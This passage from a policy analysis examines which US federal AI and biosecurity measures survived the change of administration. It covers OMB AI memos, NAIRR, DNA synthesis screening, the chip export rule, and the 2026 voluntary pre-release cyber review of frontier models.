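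Five departments neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security. At the time, Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them from a database. A partial shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

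The written rules have lasted better than the public record of their use. Because two departments that make many decisions about arrest and immigration had no public inventory, outsiders could not check whether they followed the practices, though a missing inventory does not prove that a department ignored them.

### The NIST risk framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It is organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023, nine months before EO 14110. GAO lists developing and updating the framework among the Commerce Department's current duties, and this duty never depended on EO 14110.

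The law gives the framework's content much less protection. The Action Plan's instruction to cut the references to misinformation, diversity and climate change did not need approval from Congress. It is unclear whether NIST has published a revised version. The deletions may have only a modest effect, since organisations can still use the framework to examine those subjects, but the government would no longer prompt them to do so.

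Agencies now also have less reason to consult the framework. OMB recommended it in both 2024 memos as a source of further advice on managing risk, but did not mention it in either 2025 memo. Because the framework is voluntary, losing these recommendations may matter more than losing a few passages.

The White House objected to particular subjects in NIST's framework, but did not ask NIST to remove the word "risk" from the title or abandon the framework's purpose.

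### Why most of the rules survived

Risk framing does not always make a measure fragile. Biden's officials presented OMB's main memo, M-24-10, as protection for people's rights and safety, and Trump's officials kept much of it, including the phrase "minimum risk management practices". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that this continuity shows widespread support for guardrails.

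Framing may still have influenced which parts OMB cut. OMB removed most of the references to equity, underserved communities and the environment, which were also targets of Trump's wider policies. But framing is a weaker explanation for the removal of the notices and opt-outs, which would help claimants of any background. OMB more likely dropped those to reduce bureaucracy, since agencies would have had to spend time and money on them.

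The 2020 Act explains why OMB replaced M-24-10 instead of simply withdrawing it, and the 2022 Act explains why the inventories continued. Trump's own record probably better explains the provisions that no statute required. In December 2020 he signed EO 13960, which set principles for trustworthy government AI and required agencies to list their uses of AI. The order was still in force in 2025, and OMB cites it throughout M-25-21. Officials could therefore keep much of Biden's policy while presenting it as Trump's. AI companies also had less reason to oppose these rules than the reporting requirement, because most of the duties fall on agencies.

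According to the dates in GAO's report, the statutory requirement for inventories expires in early 2028, before the next change of president, unless Congress extends it. OMB's duty to update its guidance lasts until 2037. One update is due by 3 April 2029, about ten weeks after the next president takes office, and the new administration will be free to rewrite most of the minimum practices.

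## Shared computing for researchers and data centers on federal land

Unlike the OMB memos, two other Biden-era measures had backers who presented them as neutral capacity from the start. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time, data and AI models. EO 14141, which Biden signed in January 2025, offered companies federal land for building AI data centers. If that framing protects a measure, both should have fared well in the transition.

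### How the NAIRR pilot worked

Few universities can afford the computers that advanced AI research needs. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to form a task force to study whether a shared national computing resource was feasible. The task force started work in 2021 and recommended building one in phases, according to NSF. Biden then ordered a pilot in EO 14110. It opened in January 2024 and was meant to last two years (Axios, 2024).

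NSF ran the pilot on contributions from 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, charities and other outside partners, rather than building a new supercomputer. Researchers and teachers applied for a share through an online portal. The Energy Department offered time on its Summit supercomputer and worked with the National Institutes of Health on secure systems for sensitive data. NVIDIA pledged $30 million, including $24 million of computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Among the much smaller contributions, Anthropic offered ten researchers on climate-related projects access to its Claude model, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society.

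These resources were modest by the industry's standards. One partner pledged a million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for a fast chip at the time, the whole donation would come to:

10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations

That is about 1.4% of the 10^26 operations above which EO 14110 required developers to report a model. It would be enough for many academic experiments but too little to train a rival to the largest commercial models. NAIRR therefore posed little competitive threat to AI companies, and they could gain from it if researchers got used to their products.

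### From a pilot to a long-term program

NSF continued the pilot after Trump revoked EO 14110, although Americans for Responsible Innovation had doubts about new projects. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, NSF promised to keep supporting the pilot as a trial of a possible full program. The AI Action Plan also backed the pilot. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the plan recommended building on the pilot's partnerships with companies, preparing a sustainable NAIRR, and improving the market for computing power so that academics and startups could get more of it.

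NSF then invited proposals for a center to run the program and chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will receive $35 million over five years. The center will operate the portal, coordinate the partners and train users. When NSF announced the award in September 2026, the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private-sector partners. GovExec (2026) described NAIRR, which had been set to expire that January, as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

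"Permanent" may be too strong a word for NAIRR. The five-year award is only slightly larger than NVIDIA's pledge to the pilot and mainly pays for staff and services. NAIRR will still depend on agencies and companies for most of its computing, and it is unclear how many of the original partners have renewed their pledges.

NSF now presents NAIRR as essential to American leadership in innovation, which fits the Action Plan. But one of NAIRR's four stated goals is to advance the interpretability (whether people can explain how models work internally), security and trustworthiness of AI. A researcher who worries about AI can therefore apply to a program that the administration values for other reasons, which is what supporters of bridging measures hope for. It is unclear how many of the 800 projects fit this description.

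### The bill to write NAIRR into law

The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR by statute. The House Science Committee first approved it in September 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025, and the committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026.

Its lead sponsor is Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had argued that Biden's reporting requirement misused the Defense Production Act. He feared that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also said researchers needed NAIRR to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". His colleagues evidently accepted a little language about risk in a measure that imposed no duties on companies.

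The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of NAIRR's special appeal than it looks, because the House Science Committee approved ten bills at that meeting, eight unanimously and two with one vote against each. The eight included the bill to codify the renamed AI Safety Institute.

In April, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). It would give NSF a year to establish NAIRR, with an office to manage it and an annual public report. Researchers, teachers and students at American institutions could use it, as could small businesses with federal funding, but not people working for certain foreign governments. NSF could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier. The bill does not authorise a specific sum.

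Under the CREATE AI Act, a president could leave NAIRR short of money and experienced managers, even if a sum were written into law. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, but Trump requested about $4 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). A statute may not protect the people in charge either. NSF's founding law of 1950 gives it a governing board, but Trump dismissed all 22 sitting members in April 2026, and their seats were still empty in early July.

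The bill has not become law. LegiScan lists the June committee vote as the latest action in the House, and in September MeriTalk described NAIRR as still lacking permanent status. NSF can keep running NAIRR, but a later director could wind it down without asking Congress.

### Two orders on data centers

Biden signed EO 14141 six days before leaving office. He told the Defense and Energy departments to lease land to companies that would build large AI data centers at their own expense. In return, the companies had to bring enough new clean power online to match their electricity use, meet labor standards, and follow security rules for their facilities and models.

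Trump did not include EO 14141 in his 78 first-day revocations. It stayed in force until 23 July 2025, when he replaced it with EO 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) summarises the new order and the plan released with it. The table compares both with the terms of Biden's order.

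| Subject | EO 14141, January 2025 | EO 14318 and the Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Defense and Energy departments | Defense, Energy and Interior departments |
| Cost | Companies pay for construction | Loans, grants, tax incentives and other help for qualifying projects |
| Electricity | New clean power to match each data center's use | Priority for power that operators can supply on demand |
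| Labor | Standards for companies on leased sites | Training and apprenticeships |
| Security | Rules for companies on leased sites | Technical standards for high-security data centers |

Trump also made building easier elsewhere. He told agencies to identify existing exemptions from environmental review and to speed up the reuse of polluted industrial land. A project can qualify for financial help if it needs more than 100 megawatts of electricity, roughly what 80,000 American homes use, or has $500 million from its main sponsor.

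The clean-power condition is gone entirely. Companies can still choose clean power, since the Action Plan's examples of on-demand power (advanced geothermal energy, nuclear fission and fusion) all emit little carbon, but they no longer have to. The labor provisions now serve a different purpose, because training more electricians does not guarantee good pay or conditions for the people who build a particular data center.

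The new security standards are narrower than Biden's rules. They are meant to protect the government's own sensitive AI work from attacks by foreign states, whereas his applied to companies on leased federal land whether or not they worked for the government.

A wish to reduce companies' costs could explain all three changes, since they would have paid to meet the conditions. The clean-power rule was also part of a climate policy that Trump was dismantling across the government, so calling data centers national infrastructure was unlikely to save it.

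### What Trump requested and what Congress gave

NSF and NIST provide a broader test because research grants and measurement laboratories are plainly capacity. Trump twice asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* puts the first request at $3.9 billion, and ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* gives the NIST request. The other figures below come from the House Science Committee. Each fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

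| Budget, in millions of dollars | NSF | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, enacted | 9,060 | 1,157 |
| Fiscal 2026, requested | About 3,900 | About 833 |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | 8,750 | 1,847 |
| Fiscal 2027, requested | 3,963 | 854 |

Congress rejected the first set of cuts by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports. The administration supported the compromise, and Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). NSF's budget fell by about 3% instead of the proposed 57%.

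NIST's budget appeared to grow by 60%, but $663 million of that budget was for one-time projects chosen by members of Congress. Without those projects, NIST had about $1,184 million, only 2% more than the year before. With the same adjustment, the proposed cut for 2027 is about 28% rather than 54%. Over half of the remaining reduction would come from closing a program that advises small manufacturers.

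Congress has not settled the 2027 budgets. A stopgap law, which the House cleared on 1 September, funds the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The House committee's figure for NSF is $7 billion, a 20% cut, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own bills on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026), proposes $8.8 billion for NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST.

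### How NSF spent less than Congress intended

Rejecting a cut did not ensure that researchers got the money. Over the past year, NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) found that by early September, NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years. The agency has two years to spend each appropriation, so it could use the 2026 money until September 2027, though Physics Today reports that doing so would break with NSF's usual practice.

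Congress had tried to prevent large shifts of money within NSF. In a report accompanying the 2026 spending law, it told the agency not to cut any directorate (a division covering a group of sciences) by more than 5% from its 2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that all six traditional research directorates were cut by more than that, losing a combined $860 million, or 16%. The directorate for technology and partnerships gained 46%. According to Eos, unnamed sources suspected that NSF was freeing money for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion program for independent research teams.

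This matters to NAIRR's users because they still need grants to pay graduate students, even when computing is free. NSF expected to fund only 7% of competitive proposals under Trump's 2027 budget request, down from 18%. A researcher might get time on a supercomputer but have no one to run the experiments.

### What the capacity label protected

Both goals outlasted the change of president, but Trump had his own reasons for wanting American leadership in AI and more data centers, and he might have kept the goals almost however they were described. NAIRR was also cheap and useful to the companies that contributed to it.

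NIST's 2027 request is a better test of the label, because it covers measurement and standards in several technologies. Trump asked for 30% more for AI, including money to raise the center's budget to $27 million from the $10 million Congress had appropriated, but 31% less for quantum technology and 33% less for biotechnology. All three are neutral-capacity work in the same agency, so the label cannot explain the difference, which probably reflects the administration's particular interest in AI. That interest did not guarantee more money. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) made AI a top priority but asked for less than in its 2025 spending plan.

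Congress did more than the label to protect the agencies' budgets. Its members also had local reasons to do so, since Widder estimates that about 80% of NSF's money goes to colleges and universities. NSF still held back much of the money, despite the label and Congress's support.

The label did not protect the safeguards attached to the data centers either. These safeguards were separate terms that companies had to meet, so Trump could drop them and keep the land offer. In NAIRR, by contrast, research on how AI systems work and fail is one of the program's uses, and removing it would not have saved any company money.

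## Two security measures: DNA synthesis screening and the chip export rule

Security framing might explain survival better than neutral framing does. The renamed center's work on weapons and cyberattacks lasted better than its other work, but the rule on foreign cloud customers stalled despite its security purpose. Two larger Biden-era measures allow a closer comparison. DNA synthesis screening was meant to stop people from buying the DNA of dangerous pathogens, and the chip export rule was meant to limit exports of advanced AI chips. Trump's officials replaced the screening measure after a long gap and abandoned the chip rule.

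### How sellers screen DNA orders

Biologists routinely email a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Someone could misuse this service to build a virus without having a sample of it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists in New York made working poliovirus from synthetic material.

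A seller that screens checks both the sequence and the customer. To check the sequence, software compares the order with databases of known sequences. Under the rules in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software examined every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. It flagged an order whose closest match was a pathogen or toxin on a government control list, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. The software also had to check the proteins that the DNA could encode, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. Each piece of double-stranded DNA has six possible translations, because cells read DNA three letters at a time and can start at any of three positions on either strand.

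In the customer check, the seller looks for signs that a buyer has no legitimate use for the material, such as a home delivery address with no research reason for it or a stated purpose that does not fit the buyer's job. A seller that remains suspicious can refuse the order and contact the FBI.

Many companies screened DNA orders voluntarily for years, but unevenly. In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 companies supplied fragments from which a skilled laboratory could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. An industry group replied that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The objection is fair because the companies might have refused a stranger.

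### The 2024 framework and the 18-month gap

Biden's EO 14110 directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money. Federally funded life scientists could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from sellers that screened. This gave the government strong influence over sellers because, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, federally funded organisations make up roughly three-quarters of American customers.

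When Biden's officials announced OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), they presented it as a policy that "helps manage the risks of AI" as well as a defence against bioweapons. Trump's revocation of EO 14110 left the framework in place but, as Mehta and Hopkins point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), put its status in doubt.

The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later Trump signed EO 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Much of the order concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes experiments that make pathogens more harmful or more contagious. In section 4(b), Trump gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework so that it took a "commonsense approach". He also asked for enforcement terms and, within 180 days, a strategy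 to cover research without federal funding.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the demand 11 days before the first deadline. It called for all federally funded institutions to use suppliers with robust screening and customer checks, and for enforcement rather than reliance on suppliers' assurances. It also proposed a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

OSTP missed the 3 August 2025 deadline by 15 months. The wider strategy, due that November, had not appeared by June 2026 either, according to Epstein and colleagues.

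Specialists disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues treat EO 14292 as having rescinded the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that the order did not explicitly rescind it, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department web page, said only that agencies would revise or replace it. The order's wording favors the second reading, because an instruction to replace a policy does not cancel it. But this made little difference to researchers. Some told Epstein and colleagues that they did not know which guidelines to follow. Some thought the 2023 voluntary guidance no longer applied either.

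The framework would have been hard to enforce anyway. Sellers certified their own compliance, and although Biden had told NIST in EO 14110 to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests, neither had finished when Trump revoked the order.

### The 2026 policy and the bills in Congress

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. Its requirements will phase in over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. The table draws on CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and on *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that has long promoted screening.

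| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Federally funded life scientists | Federally funded life scientists |
| Proof that a seller screens | The seller's own statement | Screening system verified by NIST; public list of approved sellers |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
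| Benchtop machines | Checks on buyers, with built-in screening recommended from October 2026 | Machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |

The new policy is stricter on almost every point. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. NIST will also test the screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them, which is useful because the threat changes. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several biotechnology organisations showed that AI-designed proteins could evade some screening tools, then helped produce a software fix that caught 97% of the malicious orders in a second attempt.

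The delay still sets back the 50-nucleotide standard for federally funded buyers by about a year. Under the old timetable in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the standard would have started on 13 October 2026.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports American experts' concerns about the policy's remaining weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could split an order into short pieces and buy them from different companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. NTI also points out that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

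The policy also depends on the president, just as the 2024 framework did. Americans for Responsible Innovation anticipated this problem in its July 2025 *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, which urged the administration to ask Congress to codify the funding requirement and extend screening to privately funded work.

Congress has not done so. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. The bill would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen orders and check customers, whoever is paying. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. In November, NTI was asking sponsors to merge the two and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027.

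### The three tiers of the chip export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS now wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining or renting the chips through other countries, and to keep most of the world's largest AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

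It divided the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, could buy them only up to a quota, with exceptions for small orders and approved data center operators.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would generally get none.

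The standard quota for a middle-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" up to the end of 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when BIS drafted the rule, scores about 15,800, so the quota came to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips

If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the quota of 50,000 chips would perform 2 × 10^19, enough to train a model with 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A middle-tier country could have trained a model as large as those that Biden had required American developers to report. The quota would have been more of an obstacle to building several such clusters or renting out computing on a large scale.

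Approved companies could exceed the quota if they met security conditions and limited where they put their chips. A cloud company with worldwide approval could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Sending a closed model's unpublished weights abroad would require a license if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the top tier. BIS did not control openly published weights, because a license requirement cannot restrict access to files that people can already download.

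### Objections and rescission

Chipmakers and cloud companies attacked the rule at once. Nvidia argued that it would hold back innovation and weaken America's lead, and Oracle objected that BIS was trying to regulate the whole commercial cloud industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that middle-tier customers who could not count on American supplies would turn to China. These companies stood to lose sales, but Smith's argument does not depend on their interests, because a quota prevents a country from building AI data centers only if the country cannot get good enough chips elsewhere.

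Allied governments disliked the ranking as much as the quotas. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, though the EU is a single market. On the day BIS announced the rule, two members of the European Commission protested that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The rule had some industry support. Anthropic favored it and asked BIS to reduce the number of chips that middle-tier buyers could get without a license, to make smuggling harder.

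On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the chip export rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Companies would have had to start complying with most of the rule two days later. The department cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that Biden had put in the second tier. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but apparently published neither in 2025.

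Instead, the administration made several narrower decisions. On the day of the announcement, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could break US export law, and issued advice on spotting buyers who might pass American chips on to China. That week, Trump visited the Gulf and announced large AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had been in the middle tier. In July, he ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. It is unclear whether the department has since issued the general replacement it promised.

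The older controls on China outlasted the rule, but Trump loosened them. In December 2025, he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS began considering such sales case by case the following month. Trump was willing to trade part of these controls for money even though they had a clearer security purpose than the quotas for Poland or Switzerland.

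### Why the outcomes differed

Both measures had a security rationale, so security framing alone cannot explain why only one kept its support. Biden's authorship of both may help explain why Trump wanted new versions, but not why he asked for a stricter screening policy and dropped the chip quotas.

Republicans had already worked on screening, however. Epstein and colleagues recount that OSTP began reviewing the government's voluntary guidance in 2018, during Trump's first term, and that the health department asked for public comments in August 2020. Biden's officials finished that work in 2023. The pandemic had also made many Republicans interested in laboratory safety, and Trump put screening in an order on that subject. He could adopt it as his own policy, much as OMB did with the rules on government AI, but the chip rule was too new for him to do the same.

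Judging by legal form, the chip rule should have been more durable than the DNA framework, which was only a policy on grants. BIS had issued the chip rule as an interim final rule that was already in effect when Trump took office, so his freeze on unfinished rules did not stop it. A final rule is normally hard to undo, but Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirements for public comment and from most court challenges to agency decisions. BIS had used these exemptions to issue the rule quickly, and a later administration could use them to repeal it just as quickly.

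Cost to industry fits the two cases better. Nvidia would have lost sales under the chip rule, whereas established DNA synthesis companies were already paying for screening and competing with firms that did not screen. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a legal requirement would give companies that meet American standards an advantage. Mehta and Hopkins report broad industry support, but warn that such rules can entrench large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. Some of that support is therefore self-interested, though this does not make screening less useful.

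Opponents of the two measures also had different arguments. Critics of the chip rule could argue against it on security grounds, since a country that buys American chips does not have to depend on Huawei. Trump's officials found this persuasive. Few people argue that selling DNA without checks makes the country safer. Epstein and colleagues describe sceptics who argue instead that screening is largely for show, because institutions already oversee their researchers. Security framing probably protects a measure best when opponents cannot also cite security as a reason to reject it.

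Even then, political support did not keep screening in operation. ARI (2026) notes that five members of Congress from each party had signed a letter asking the White House for mandatory screening, and in June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for something similar in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). For 18 months researchers could not tell what the policy required, even though hardly anyone in power opposed it. Trump had reopened the framework before a replacement was ready, and no statute required OSTP to finish one or agencies to enforce the old rules in the meantime.

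## The return of pre-release review in 2026

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after revoking EO 14110, Trump signed EO 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before anyone else has access. Pre-release review, like DNA synthesis screening, was a Biden-era concern that returned with a security rationale. It is a better test of the effect of framing than screening is, because Trump had refused to sign a nearly identical draft twelve days earlier.

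### Mythos and the White House's change of course

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The company considered it too dangerous to release to the public, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026).

A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help defenders such as hospitals and banks fix them, but it can also help criminals break in first. It therefore matters who gets such a model first, and this concern shaped the order that followed.

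The center signed three more testing agreements in early May, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The agreements only extended the center's existing work, but several departments were also negotiating the text of an executive order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support.

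Some of Trump's allies wanted him to go further. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged him to sign the order and called for more government oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

### The draft that Trump refused to sign

Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, had persuaded the administration to drop the order, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

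Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays reports that Sacks told Trump companies were already cooperating and that federal review could slow them down and help China. Sacks also reportedly feared that a voluntary system would one day become mandatory. Trump made the argument about China to reporters. Politico offered a more mundane explanation, that some chief executives could not attend the ceremony, but this would not explain why the text later changed.

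A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026), using a dismissive word for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. This described the draft poorly, as the full text published by Gizmodo shows. The draft's statement of purpose is about cyber defence, American talent and global dominance, and nothing in it concerns AI escaping human control.

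The version Trump signed on 2 June has almost the same wording as the 21 May draft. In the section on reviewing models, the only substantive change is that the government gets access for up to 30 days instead of up to 90. The draft already made the review voluntary and contained a ban on licensing, though several news reports suggested larger concessions between the two versions. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, for example, credits Sacks with securing a voluntary review as well as the shorter period, and with pushing for the licensing ban. Sacks may have won the voluntary review and the ban in an earlier round.

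The shorter period mattered because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so 90 days could have taken up most of a release cycle. If a developer planned to give a new model to its first outside partners on 31 October, the government could have asked for access from 2 August under the draft, but only from 1 October under the signed order. Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also said officials had agreed that the order would apply only to models, such as Mythos, with a meaningful step up in cyber capabilities, and not to every new version.

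### How the review is supposed to work

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA until 1 August to set up the review, in consultation with the White House and NIST. It has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
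2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model next, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before the model spreads.

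Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often described it as a period before public release. The public may have to wait longer, and Trump set no limit on how long the partners can have the model first.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under that section and leaves their powers under other laws intact. A standard clause at the end of the order also prevents developers from enforcing its terms in court.

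Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to help companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House launched it on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name GOLD EAGLE. Companies that share information about flaws rely on legal protections from a 2015 statute, and a senior official admitted that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September, and the Senate voted in August to extend them only until 11 December. The newest part of the system therefore relies on a temporary statute, one of the weakest kinds because it lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

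### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could block a model without relying on that order. BIS told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The company probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises other developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

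Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records on model review, sets out the sequence of events in its *Complaint* (2026). BIS restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. It relied on an export control power that, according to the complaint, nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a limited group of trusted partners chosen by government agencies. Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had added safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

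OpenAI was more accommodating. It announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank is a firm critic of Trump, but its description fits the events of June and July well. One company lost its market for 18 days, and another then waited 12 days for approval it did not legally need. Cathy McMorris Rodgers had feared that Biden's reporting requirement would lead to a system of permissions, but it never delayed a model. Trump's officials delayed three models within six weeks of the signing of an order that disclaimed any aim of creating such a system.

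It is harder to know whether the description still fits, because that depends on what happens when a developer declines to take part, and the terms of participation are secret.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August, a White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini reported that officials discussed the framework the next day with a larger group that included Microsoft (*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Officials did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would see the details.

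It is unclear which companies have joined. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but a week later Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that no participant had publicly described a final agreement. Companies that attended and supported the plan in principle may not have promised to hand over their next models.

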